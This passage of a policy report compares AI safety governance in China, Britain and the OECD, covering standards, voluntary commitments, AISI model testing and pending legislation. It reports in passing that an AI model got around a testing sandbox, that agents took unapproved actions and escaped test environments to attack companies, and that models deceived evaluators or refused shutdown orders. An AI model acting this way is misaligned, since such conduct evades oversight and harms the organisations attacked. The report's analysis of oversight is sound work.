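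Still, these requirements are far more exact than the AI Safety Commitments, under which each company chooses its own "realistic" risk baseline. An assessor using the standard can find that a company has failed, and a single missed result makes the item non-compliant. The reference methods also cover more than the model. They include sampling at least a tenth of a company's records on its data sources, reading its contracts with data suppliers and interviewing the person responsible for intellectual property. CAICT cannot demand any of this from its signatories. But the company may carry out the first assessment itself, with one employee interviewing another.

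### How a recommended standard becomes compulsory

The "T" in the standard's number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended, so a company may formally ignore it. In practice, though, the Interim Measures require a filing, officials need criteria for judging it, and the standard's introduction states that it supports filing and registration. A developer could try to prove in some other way that its service is safe, but its launch would be on hold until it had convinced two levels of officials, and few companies are likely to consider that worth the effort.

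The arrangement resembles European co-regulation, except that the European Union explicitly offers companies another route, while in China the alternative exists mostly in theory.

It also lets the regulator tighten its tests without new legislation. The finished standard took effect 21 months after TC260's technical document, longer than it took to revise the voluntary commitments. The delay did little harm because question banks for filings already drew on the earlier document.

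The companies helped write the test they have to pass. The standard names 41 drafting organisations, including Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI, iFlytek and the cloud arms of Alibaba and Huawei. All of these companies or their parents signed the AI Safety Commitments. CAICT is not among the drafters. A company that might hope to gain influence by answering CAICT's questions can therefore gain it more directly by helping to draft TC260's standard, which determines whether a product can launch.

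The standard is precise, but compliance with parts of it may go unchecked. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the text into English, said it was unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how fast they update their models. In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that compliance testing still had gaps. He said regular professional tests were urgently needed for contaminated training data, for backdoors (hidden ways in) in open-source components and for the strength of a model's guardrails, according to a report by the state broadcaster CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). The standard's requirement that companies inspect their models for backdoors had by then been in force for ten months.

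### The rule on human-like services

In April 2026 the CAC, China's main planning agency and the Ministry of Public Security issued binding interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction, a type of product that was already popular. The measures became enforceable on 15 July, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* interprets the measures as encouraging AI companions in principle, subject to defined requirements, while banning AI partners for minors.

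ByteDance and Alibaba acted before the deadline, without first being fined. The South China Morning Post reported that month, in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026), that they would withdraw the feature. CAICT asked much less of companies in its request for information, and some signatories still disclosed nothing.

The withdrawal is good evidence that the CAC can get two of China's largest technology companies to change a product within about three months. But switching off a feature is the easiest way to comply with a rule about it, and the companies may simply have needed more time to build the safeguards. The withdrawal also does not establish that fewer teenagers now have an AI partner, since some may have moved to a smaller app.

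### Severe risks

Chinese law strictly regulates what a chatbot may say, but does much less to address the risk that a model could help someone build a weapon or could itself act against the wishes of the people running it. TC260's 2024 document mentioned long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and misuse for cyberattacks and in biology. None of these appears by name in the standard's list of 31 risks. Instructions for making a dangerous pathogen would presumably count as content that endangers national security, but a company could write its 50 questions on national security without including one about biology.

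The standard's list of 31 categories also concerns content, while some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved actions. In one, Reuters reported, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox (an environment meant to contain a model) at the UK's AI Security Institute. A model could do that without producing any text the standard forbids.

On this evidence, China addresses severe risks mainly in voluntary texts. In the sixth of the AI Safety Commitments, companies promise research on frontier safety, and since February 2026 CAICT's benchmark has included tests for deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But the most detailed Chinese text on these risks comes from the regulator's side.

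#### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. The committee prepared it under the CAC's guidance with research institutes, companies and specialist bodies, including the CAC's technical centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The framework is not mandatory. In an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes it as a benchmark that regulators may follow when managing the risks of AI products. The national standard also began as a technical document without the status of a standard, so a developer would be unwise to dismiss the framework.

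The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024, included the risk that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second version, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) treat the second version as a roadmap for standards and see growing concern in it about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

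Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* offers an explanation for why the CAC works like this. After its rules on generative AI, the regulator was in no hurry to issue more binding rules, and TC260's annual updates let it keep its influence. If that's right, the CAC also coordinates companies through non-binding guidance. Its advantage over CAICT is that the companies reading its advice also need its approval.

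The third version focuses on agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a Korean commentary, describes an appendix that would have operators manage an agent somewhat like an employee. They would give it a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, require human approval for high-risk operations, and cancel its credentials and end leftover processes when they retire it. The framework also grades risks on five levels and discusses real cases of models that deceived their evaluators or refused an order to shut down.

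It also has plenty on content and politics. According to OhmyNews, the risks it lists include threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity. It classes foreign export controls that cut off supplies as a safety risk inherent in AI. The voluntary texts therefore cover both content and catastrophic risks, while the filing tests cover mainly content.

Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, who supports the framework, told the state broadcaster that its approach to verification combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and follow-up inspections by regulators. The AI Safety Commitments already produce roughly the same kind of company assessments. The third-party checks and inspections would go beyond what CAICT has attempted and fill the gap it acknowledged in January 2026, but a non-binding framework can't oblige a company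 to admit inspectors.

In the same broadcast, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggested that industry bodies compile collections of AI safety cases for other organisations to consult, and that they help develop standards that could eventually become national ones. The proposal resembles CAICT's own work.

#### First steps towards binding rules on loss of control

The internet regulator, the CAC, has begun to treat loss of control as a present problem. In May 2026 it issued a policy with the planning agency and the industry ministry that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents. Developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour by an agent and to recover from it, and users should keep the final decision. Reuters, which calls the document both a policy and a set of rules, reports no penalties and no numerical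 threshold for judging whether a developer has improved enough.

On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes, get around safety limits and attack real systems outside. Concordia AI covered the regulator's warnings later that month, under a headline that also mentioned risks where AI meets biology. CAICT had already discussed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse in 2024 reports, according to Concordia AI's review of that year. Unlike CAICT, the CAC can block a product.

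The most important development is probably the mandatory national standard on agent safety that China has started to draft. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Unlike a warning, the standard would be binding, even without a filing procedure, and it would cover some of the risks of AI agents as well as chatbots.

The groundwork is fairly advanced. TC260 has published a 90-page report that matches 11 security threats from agents with countermeasures, such as limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Concordia AI found that the report concentrates on near-term problems, including data leaks and unauthorised use of tools. In May 2026, the committee's AI safety group discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting that drew people from more than 200 organisations, according to Trivium China's *China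 holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). If the mandatory standard follows the agent report, it will cover leaks and misused tools in detail and give less space to models that resist control.

TC260 also continues to produce purely advisory texts. Its May 2026 ethics and safety guidelines recommend human control and emergency intervention at key stages of an AI application, and recommend that users not let AI replace their real relationships. The committee describes the guidelines as a "principle-based and reference technical document" (quoted in World Internet Conference, 2026). Within about two months, binding rules applied to AI companions, but human control was still largely covered by guidance.

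### Where a national AI law stands

China has no comprehensive AI law, and the government has published no official draft. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* reports that the legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026. The government had described a law as "under preparation" in May 2024. Two months later, an official of the legislature indicated that the legislature would move gradually, preferring to apply existing rules flexibly or pass minor legislation.

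It has largely kept to that. The revised Cybersecurity Law contains a clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirements in it. Legal 500 considers the clause more important because it puts AI governance into a statute and provides a basis for later regulations. Both can be right, since the clause may make it easier for the CAC to justify its next rule even though it required nothing new of developers when the revision passed.

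Scholars have gone much further than the legislature, though their proposals are not legally binding. A model law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes a dedicated AI regulator, separate duties for foundation models and licences for high-risk activities. Another proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, would also apply to AI activities abroad that may affect China's national security or public interests.

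President Xi Jinping gave the subject more political weight in July 2026, when he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from a group that campaigns on AI risk, presents the speech as evidence that China is willing to cooperate. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* identifies it as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but doubts that it shows concern about AI systems pursuing their own aims.

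Chinese companies face the threat of regulation even though the law is progressing slowly. The CAC regulated chatbots in 2023 and AI companions in 2026 without waiting for a comprehensive statute, and the second rule took effect about three months after publication. A developer deciding how much effort to put into a voluntary promise about agents therefore has more reason to watch the mandatory agent standard than the legislature's work plan.

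## United Kingdom: the Seoul commitments and the AI Security Institute

Britain has no law that requires developers to file their models or explain how they test them, so its government has had to ask for this information. It started in the autumn of 2023, more than a year before CAICT, as it prepared to host an international AI safety summit. The Technology Secretary asked seven companies to outline their safety policies in nine areas. MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

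The UK government explained why it asked about each area. For example, it asked about checks on training data because they can help a company find and remove material that would make a model more dangerous, and about monitoring for misuse because people can use a model to cause harm after its release. Like CAICT, the government hoped that companies would learn from each other's answers.

The companies published their policies on 27 October 2023, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The same day, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which described what good policies might contain.

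This made the British exercise much easier to check than the later Chinese one. In Britain, each company produced a document under its own name, and the government supplied a list to compare it with. CAICT condensed the answers it received into 43 practices and did not identify which companies followed each one.

Almost immediately, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge drew 42 practices from the government's paper and had 15 researchers in AI safety, governance, risk and forecasting score the company policies against them. A policy earned two points for each practice it clearly met, one for each it might meet and none for each it failed to meet. The centre totalled each company's points and put its spreadsheet online so that readers could enter their own scores.

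The maximum score for the 42 practices is 84 points. A company whose policy was vague about everything could get 42, and so could one that fully met half of the practices and ignored the rest. The total doesn't distinguish between them, although the second company would be much easier to hold to its word. The researchers also scored only documents, so a well-written policy could earn full marks for a procedure that the company had barely begun to use. Companies had published their policies on the same day as the government's list, so some may have lost points for things they did but hadn't thought to mention.

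MIRI considered most of the government's requests reasonable, but objected that company policies did not address some key priorities at all. If MIRI is right, a company could have scored 84 and still left serious risks unaddressed.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The 2023 request covered what companies were already doing. In May 2024, at a summit hosted jointly by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies made new promises by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, which appears in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out three outcomes.

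1. Companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. They set thresholds for severe risks, explain how they will keep each risk below its threshold, and check whether their safeguards are adequate.

2. Companies are accountable for keeping the first set of promises. They assign roles and responsibilities, provide enough resources and keep their internal governance under review.

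3. Companies are suitably transparent about their approach to outsiders, including governments.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that a threshold marks the point at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it. For example, a company might decide that it cannot tolerate a model that would guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It would then have to test for that ability, decide which safeguards would make the model acceptable, and hold the model back if the safeguards fell short. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a system at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

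This promise is much more serious than a pledge to test, because it can prevent a company from releasing a product. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a developer that wants to avoid withholding models could choose a threshold that no model is likely to reach for years.

Each signatory also promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This was the easiest of the Seoul promises to verify, because anyone can check whether a framework has been published.

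#### How many Chinese companies signed?

Accounts of the Chinese signatories differ mainly because the list grew. Zhipu was the only one in May 2024. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, as did two American companies, Magic and Nvidia, bringing the total number of signatories to 20. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the new organisations in an update of 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, although the companies may have agreed earlier.

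One Chinese company signed the Seoul commitments at the start, and three had signed by the end. All three also signed the Chinese commitments of December 2024. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and DeepSeek signed only the Chinese text, so the Seoul promise to withhold a dangerous model never covered most of China's leading developers.

### Who published a framework

The research organisation METR, which tests what AI systems can do, keeps track of the published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Comparing its list with the signatories gives this picture:

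| | Published a framework | No published framework in METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
| Signed later | Magic, Nvidia | 01.AI, MiniMax |

So 60% of the signatories had published a frontier safety framework, the easiest commitment to check. CAICT received disclosures from a larger share of its signatories, 18 of 22, but it asked for less and did not identify the four that disclosed nothing. The eight Seoul signatories without a published framework are easy to identify, and they include all three Chinese signatories. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline. Customers or journalists could still hold it against a company, though probably few Samsung or IBM customers have asked for a frontier safety framework.

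Some of the eight may have decided they were not building frontier models. That would be a fair reason not to write a long policy on catastrophic risk, but it would not explain why they signed.

The Seoul commitments also don't explain all twelve frameworks. METR dates the first of these policies to September 2023, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published one before the summit, so at most nine companies published because of Seoul. By December 2025 METR was comparing the frameworks with the European code of practice and a new Californian law. It will be even harder to tell whether companies publish later frameworks to keep a promise or to prepare for a legal duty.

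In its first study, in August 2024, METR found that every company safety policy it examined used capability thresholds, which name abilities that would make a model dangerous. The companies therefore agree on the basic design but not on where the limits belong. A House of Commons committee that questioned developers in 2026 heard that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

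*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses in more detail what the twelve documents commit each company to do. It applies 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible. This standard is more demanding than the commitments themselves, which a company could meet with a short document. Stelling and colleagues have a good reason for the extra scrutiny, because new laws increasingly build the frameworks into their reporting requirements. A law that holds a company to whatever its framework contains will be weak if the framework is vague.

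### When a company rewrites its promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was one of the earliest frameworks and, for a time, one of the strictest. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in a comprehensive rewrite of the policy in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic instead promised to publish safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of its models.

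Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also pointed out that governments had been slow to act.

The argument has some merit, because a pause by one company does little good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later, and the company that paused would have less money and influence to devote to safety. But the same reasoning weakens every voluntary promise that puts a company at a disadvantage, since a competitor can decline to make it. It is a better argument for rules that bind everyone, such as China's 2023 chatbot rules.

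Anthropic did not need permission to change its policy. The Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model with unacceptable risks still applied, but no official had the power to decide whether the new policy was compatible with it, and governments could only complain.

Anthropic's rewrite was at least public, so anyone could compare the old policy with the new one and see what had been removed, and journalists did so at once. If the pledge had been one of many in an anonymous summary like CAICT's, Anthropic could have dropped it without anyone outside the company noticing.

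### What the AI Security Institute adds

The frameworks describe what companies intend, while Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines how their models behave. The government announced it in October 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is a state body and employs more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister Kanishka Narayan. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

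AISI's most valuable work is testing models before their release. A developer gives the institute early access to a model, and staff try to find out what it can do and how easily they can get past its safeguards. The developer can then choose whether to fix any problems before launch, and AISI cannot order a delay.

Testing can reveal things that the developer doesn't know and so couldn't include in its answers to CAICT or the Technology Secretary. In August 2026, for example, AISI reported that agents in its tests had taken actions nobody had approved.

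The timing of a test also matters. CAICT tested the 15 coding models after their developers had published them. A problem that AISI finds a month before launch may never reach the public, but a tester needs the developer's cooperation to see an unreleased model. Once a company has published a model's weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, AISI can test the model without asking, but the developer can no longer withdraw it.

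AISI also released Inspect, a free software tool for running evaluations, in 2024, so that small developers and foreign institutes don't have to build their own. Its 2025 guidance on safeguards against misuse sets out the argument a developer should be able to make, covering what the safeguards must achieve, how they work, what evidence shows that they are good enough, and how the company will keep checking them after release. Following this guidance is optional, as is following CAICT's report. The report explains how to build a guardrail, while AISI's guidance concentrates on how a company can show that the guardrail works, which is what an outside checker needs.

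The government now wants this expertise to shape international standards. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised an initial list of areas where AISI wanted to see progress. At the end of November, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said that AISI would publish details of new standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting.

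AISI also has influence inside the government. On 30 November 2026, at Burnham's request, it published a letter warning that existing safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The letter concluded that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, although AISI was highly uncertain about this. Burnham quoted this conclusion to a parliamentary committee the same day. The Straits Times published extracts from the letter in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. AISI would have found it much harder to write such a letter with authority if it had relied on company questionnaires.

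### Access by permission

AISI can test models before release only if the companies allow it, and they were slow to do so. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had yet to give the institute pre-release access to their models, although they had supported the idea at the 2023 summit. They had practical reasons to hesitate, since the weeks before a launch are busy and a leak would be expensive. But the summit had encouraged the public to expect these tests, and AISI had no power to require them.

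Access then improved considerably. By 2026 AISI was routinely testing advanced models before public release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This improvement deserves some weight, because sceptics could reasonably have predicted in 2024 that the companies would keep refusing access.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until American officials had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request, and Business Standard reports that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. An unnamed American official told Politico that the US government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners.

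Henry de Zoete, the director of AISI, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. De Zoete noted that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models representing jumps in capability across the industry.

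The American government changed its mind within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could share models with AISI again, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day the British government confirmed in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the United States. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models under test.

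The interruption was short, but it exposed a weakness that AISI can't fix by doing better work. The companies had not lost confidence in its tests. They had been asked to stop by the US government, and had no legal duty to Britain to set against that request. A British law would have given them a legal reason to refuse the US request, and would have penalised them for not cooperating with Britain. A company with its headquarters, data centres and largest customers in the United States might still have complied with the US request, though, and accepted a British fine.

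In late November Burnham was still offering companies voluntary independent evaluations by AISI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

### The missing AI bill

In July 2024, Britain's newly elected Labour government said it would seek to establish legislation for the developers of the most powerful AI models. Twenty months later it had published neither a bill nor a consultation, a delay criticised in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. The government's programme of May 2026 contained no dedicated AI bill. According to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026), it instead proposed "sandboxes", where businesses can test AI products under controlled conditions when existing rules would slow them down.

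In terms of the shadow of hierarchy, this is a weak threat. Ministers promised a law for two years without producing a draft, so companies had little reason to strengthen their voluntary commitments to avoid legislation.

In summer 2026, AI agents escaped their test environments and attacked real companies, which put more pressure on Parliament. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI, but it was unlikely to get far without the government's backing, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for an AI bill in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026). Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which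 risks they should address.

In a speech in October, Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release a system whose risks they could not control. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told IT Pro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). A duty to report incidents was only under consideration, and it might apply to the hospitals and utilities that suffer an attack but not to the companies whose models carried it out.

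Narayan had opened by recalling that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed its first four inspectors. With AI, Britain has done the reverse and has more than a hundred experts but no law for them to enforce.

#### The cyber security bill

The nearest thing to binding rules is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns essential services such as energy, water and health. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with the details to follow in secondary legislation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the new clause would go much further, giving the government very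 broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

Both could be right, because a government can take a broad power and announce a narrow use for it. But if the power is as broad as Smith thinks, ministers have said surprisingly little about it. Burnham's statement six weeks later describes the bill's duties on essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, including a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks, but doesn't mention inspections of AI developers. Developers can't know what the clause will require of them until ministers write the secondary legislation.

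In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience, an idea the government was rejecting, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

#### Should AISI become the regulator?

The most developed proposal came on 18 November from the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, of independent verification of developers' safety claims and of any power to stop unsafe development.

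Under the proposal, the Society for Computers & Law explains, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training, prohibit a release or suspend a service.

If the two bodies stay separate, engineers at a company may speak more freely to AISI, which can't fine them and has spent three years building such relationships. But the separation might not reassure companies much. If AISI's findings go to a regulator that can stop a launch, a cautious lawyer will treat a conversation with AISI as a conversation with the regulator. The committee's proposal would make up for some lost frankness with a legal right of access, which would also have been useful in September.

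A more basic objection to a British bill is that most frontier models come from elsewhere. Narayan acknowledged this in his speech and added that openly distributed models make it impossible for any country to isolate itself. A British regulator could keep a dangerous service off the British market, but it couldn't stop a company in California from training the model or people in Britain from downloading one already released openly. That is a good reason to seek international rules as well, but a domestic law would still be useful because powers of access and incident reporting would let the government learn things it now learns only if companies choose to share them.

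Burnham has focused on international action. On 30 November he announced no AI bill, but called for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, built on four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. The Commons committee wants similar independent checks in the UK, where no law yet provides for them.

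### A pledge brokered by the King

While Parliament argued, leading AI companies agreed to another set of promises outside government. King Charles brought industry leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, which promotes relations between Britain and the United States, then ran confidential discussions to draft a text. The resulting Dumfries House Principles appeared on 4 December. Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026).

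Some of the ten principles describe AI as a driver of human progress, treat prudence with the most advanced models as "common sense" and call on developers to build in safety, honesty and transparency from the start, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Others concern the environment, fair sharing of benefits and burdens, and opportunities in work and education. The organisers did not intend to prescribe a regulatory system, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026).

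This is a weaker safety commitment than the ones made in Seoul. In 2024 companies promised to set thresholds, publish a document by a certain date and withhold a model that was too dangerous. A promise to regard prudence as common sense is so vague that it would be hard to show a company had broken it. The King could attract chief executives who might have ignored an invitation from a ministry, but he has no technical staff to follow up with them a year later.

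The text is firmer in one passage, which calls for absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems, and acknowledges that these will need international agreement. It also says that anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held accountable, Infobae reports, citing the Guardian. Stuart Russell, who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies could not go on deciding alone what happens. He said the companies were warning of existential risks from their own products while governments offered them tax breaks and data centres.

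## The OECD questionnaire and Singapore's testing pilot

In 2023 the British government asked seven companies to describe their safety policies. That year the Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies began work that led to a permanent questionnaire about how organisations manage the risks of AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which compares policies and sets common standards for its member governments, runs the questionnaire. In early 2025 Singapore ran a pilot that paired organisations using AI with outside specialists who tested their applications.

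### The Hiroshima code

The questionnaire exists to monitor a voluntary code, the International Code of Conduct of the Hiroshima AI Process. G7 leaders launched the process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, and ministers adopted the code that December, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from two American research organisations.

The code lists 11 voluntary actions for developers of advanced AI. Six are to identify and reduce risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards, report publicly on what their systems can and can't do, share information about incidents, adopt risk management policies and secure their systems. The other five concern labels for AI-generated content, safety research, work on global problems such as health and climate change, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

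Much of this resembles the Chinese commitments that CAICT drafted. The code also leaves each developer to decide how much testing is enough, so the G7 needed a way to find out what developers were doing. In 2024 it asked the OECD to design one. After a trial that summer, the OECD opened the resulting questionnaire on 7 February 2025 and invited developers to send their first reports by 15 April (OECD, 2025).

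Unlike most state-affiliated technical bodies, the OECD's secretariat serves several governments at once. This saves companies work because they can write one report for officials in many countries. But it weakens the shadow of hierarchy, the threat of binding rules if voluntary measures fail. CAICT belongs to a ministry that can make rules for Chinese companies, while the OECD's members would each have to pass their own law. A company that ignores the questionnaire therefore has little reason to expect a specific penalty or new rule.

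### What organisations report

The 2025 version had 39 questions in seven sections. These are examples, slightly shortened:

| Section | A typical question |
|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | How do you test whether a model is ready to leave development? |
| Risk management and security | How do you limit access to unreleased model weights? |
| Transparency | Do you publish documentation on a system's capabilities and limitations? |
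| Governance and incidents | Do you train relevant staff in your risk management practices? |
| Content authentication | Can users identify content that your AI generated? |
| Safety research | What research do you support to reduce social or environmental risks? |
| Human and global interests | Do you support education about AI? |

The questionnaire covers much more than a model test could. For example, one of its security questions is whether the developer checks for insider threats, which no test of a chatbot would reveal.

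An organisation can take part if it is based in an OECD country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or in a country that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 countries that supported the Hiroshima process but whose organisations could not submit reports. One was the United Arab Emirates, home to two signatories of the Seoul commitments, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. No Chinese organisation appears in the OECD's list of reports.

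The OECD publishes every report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it. This is far more open than CAICT's anonymous summary of 43 practices, but organisations must leave out anything confidential. The OECD can request further information that it will not publish, which could partly make up for these omissions.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat checks only that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. It does not assess whether the answers are true or the practices are good. Organisations must instead attest that their information is accurate to the best of their knowledge.

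The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list of participants for giving inaccurate information, acting contrary to its report or failing to report again within a year. This is a mild sanction that the Chinese commitments lack. Because the secretariat doesn't examine the substance of reports, the OECD would probably depend on a journalist, a competitor or a former employee to discover that one was false.

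### The first reports

The OECD (2025) announced its analysis of the first submissions that September. The paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, several large Japanese technology and telecoms companies, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, a summary of the first 19 reports, found that every participant described several layers of protection, such as secure test environments, restrictions on what a model produces and monitoring after release. Most also said they were fitting AI into their existing risk management or setting up separate arrangements for it. But "several layers" could describe a frontier developer's months of red-teaming or a small consultancy's filters and access controls, so these similarities show little about how well any particular system was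 protected.

Large companies concentrated on risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones wrote about problems in their own industries. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds at which they would add safeguards. Companies that sell to the public often published documents about their models, but those that sell to other businesses tended to put such information in contracts, where outsiders can't read it. Some companies were more open about training data than others. Only a few large companies had made much progress with watermarks and other technical means of identifying AI-generated content.

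Bogen and colleagues reviewed all 24 reports available by late November 2025 and were more critical. They found that most answers were general and hard for outsiders to verify. Organisations described red-teaming but rarely gave an error rate or a benchmark score. Most did not clearly separate current practices from plans, so a reader could easily mistake a pilot project for an established safeguard.

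This was partly because many items in the questionnaire asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. On privacy, for instance, companies tended to confirm that they had policies but gave few details of how they kept personal information out of a model's answers.

The reports were also hard to compare. Thirteen described practices across the whole organisation, one concentrated on particular models, and ten did both. A customer would have trouble comparing two suppliers if one described a model and the other described how it was organised internally. The reports ranged from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues, though length is a poor measure of quality.

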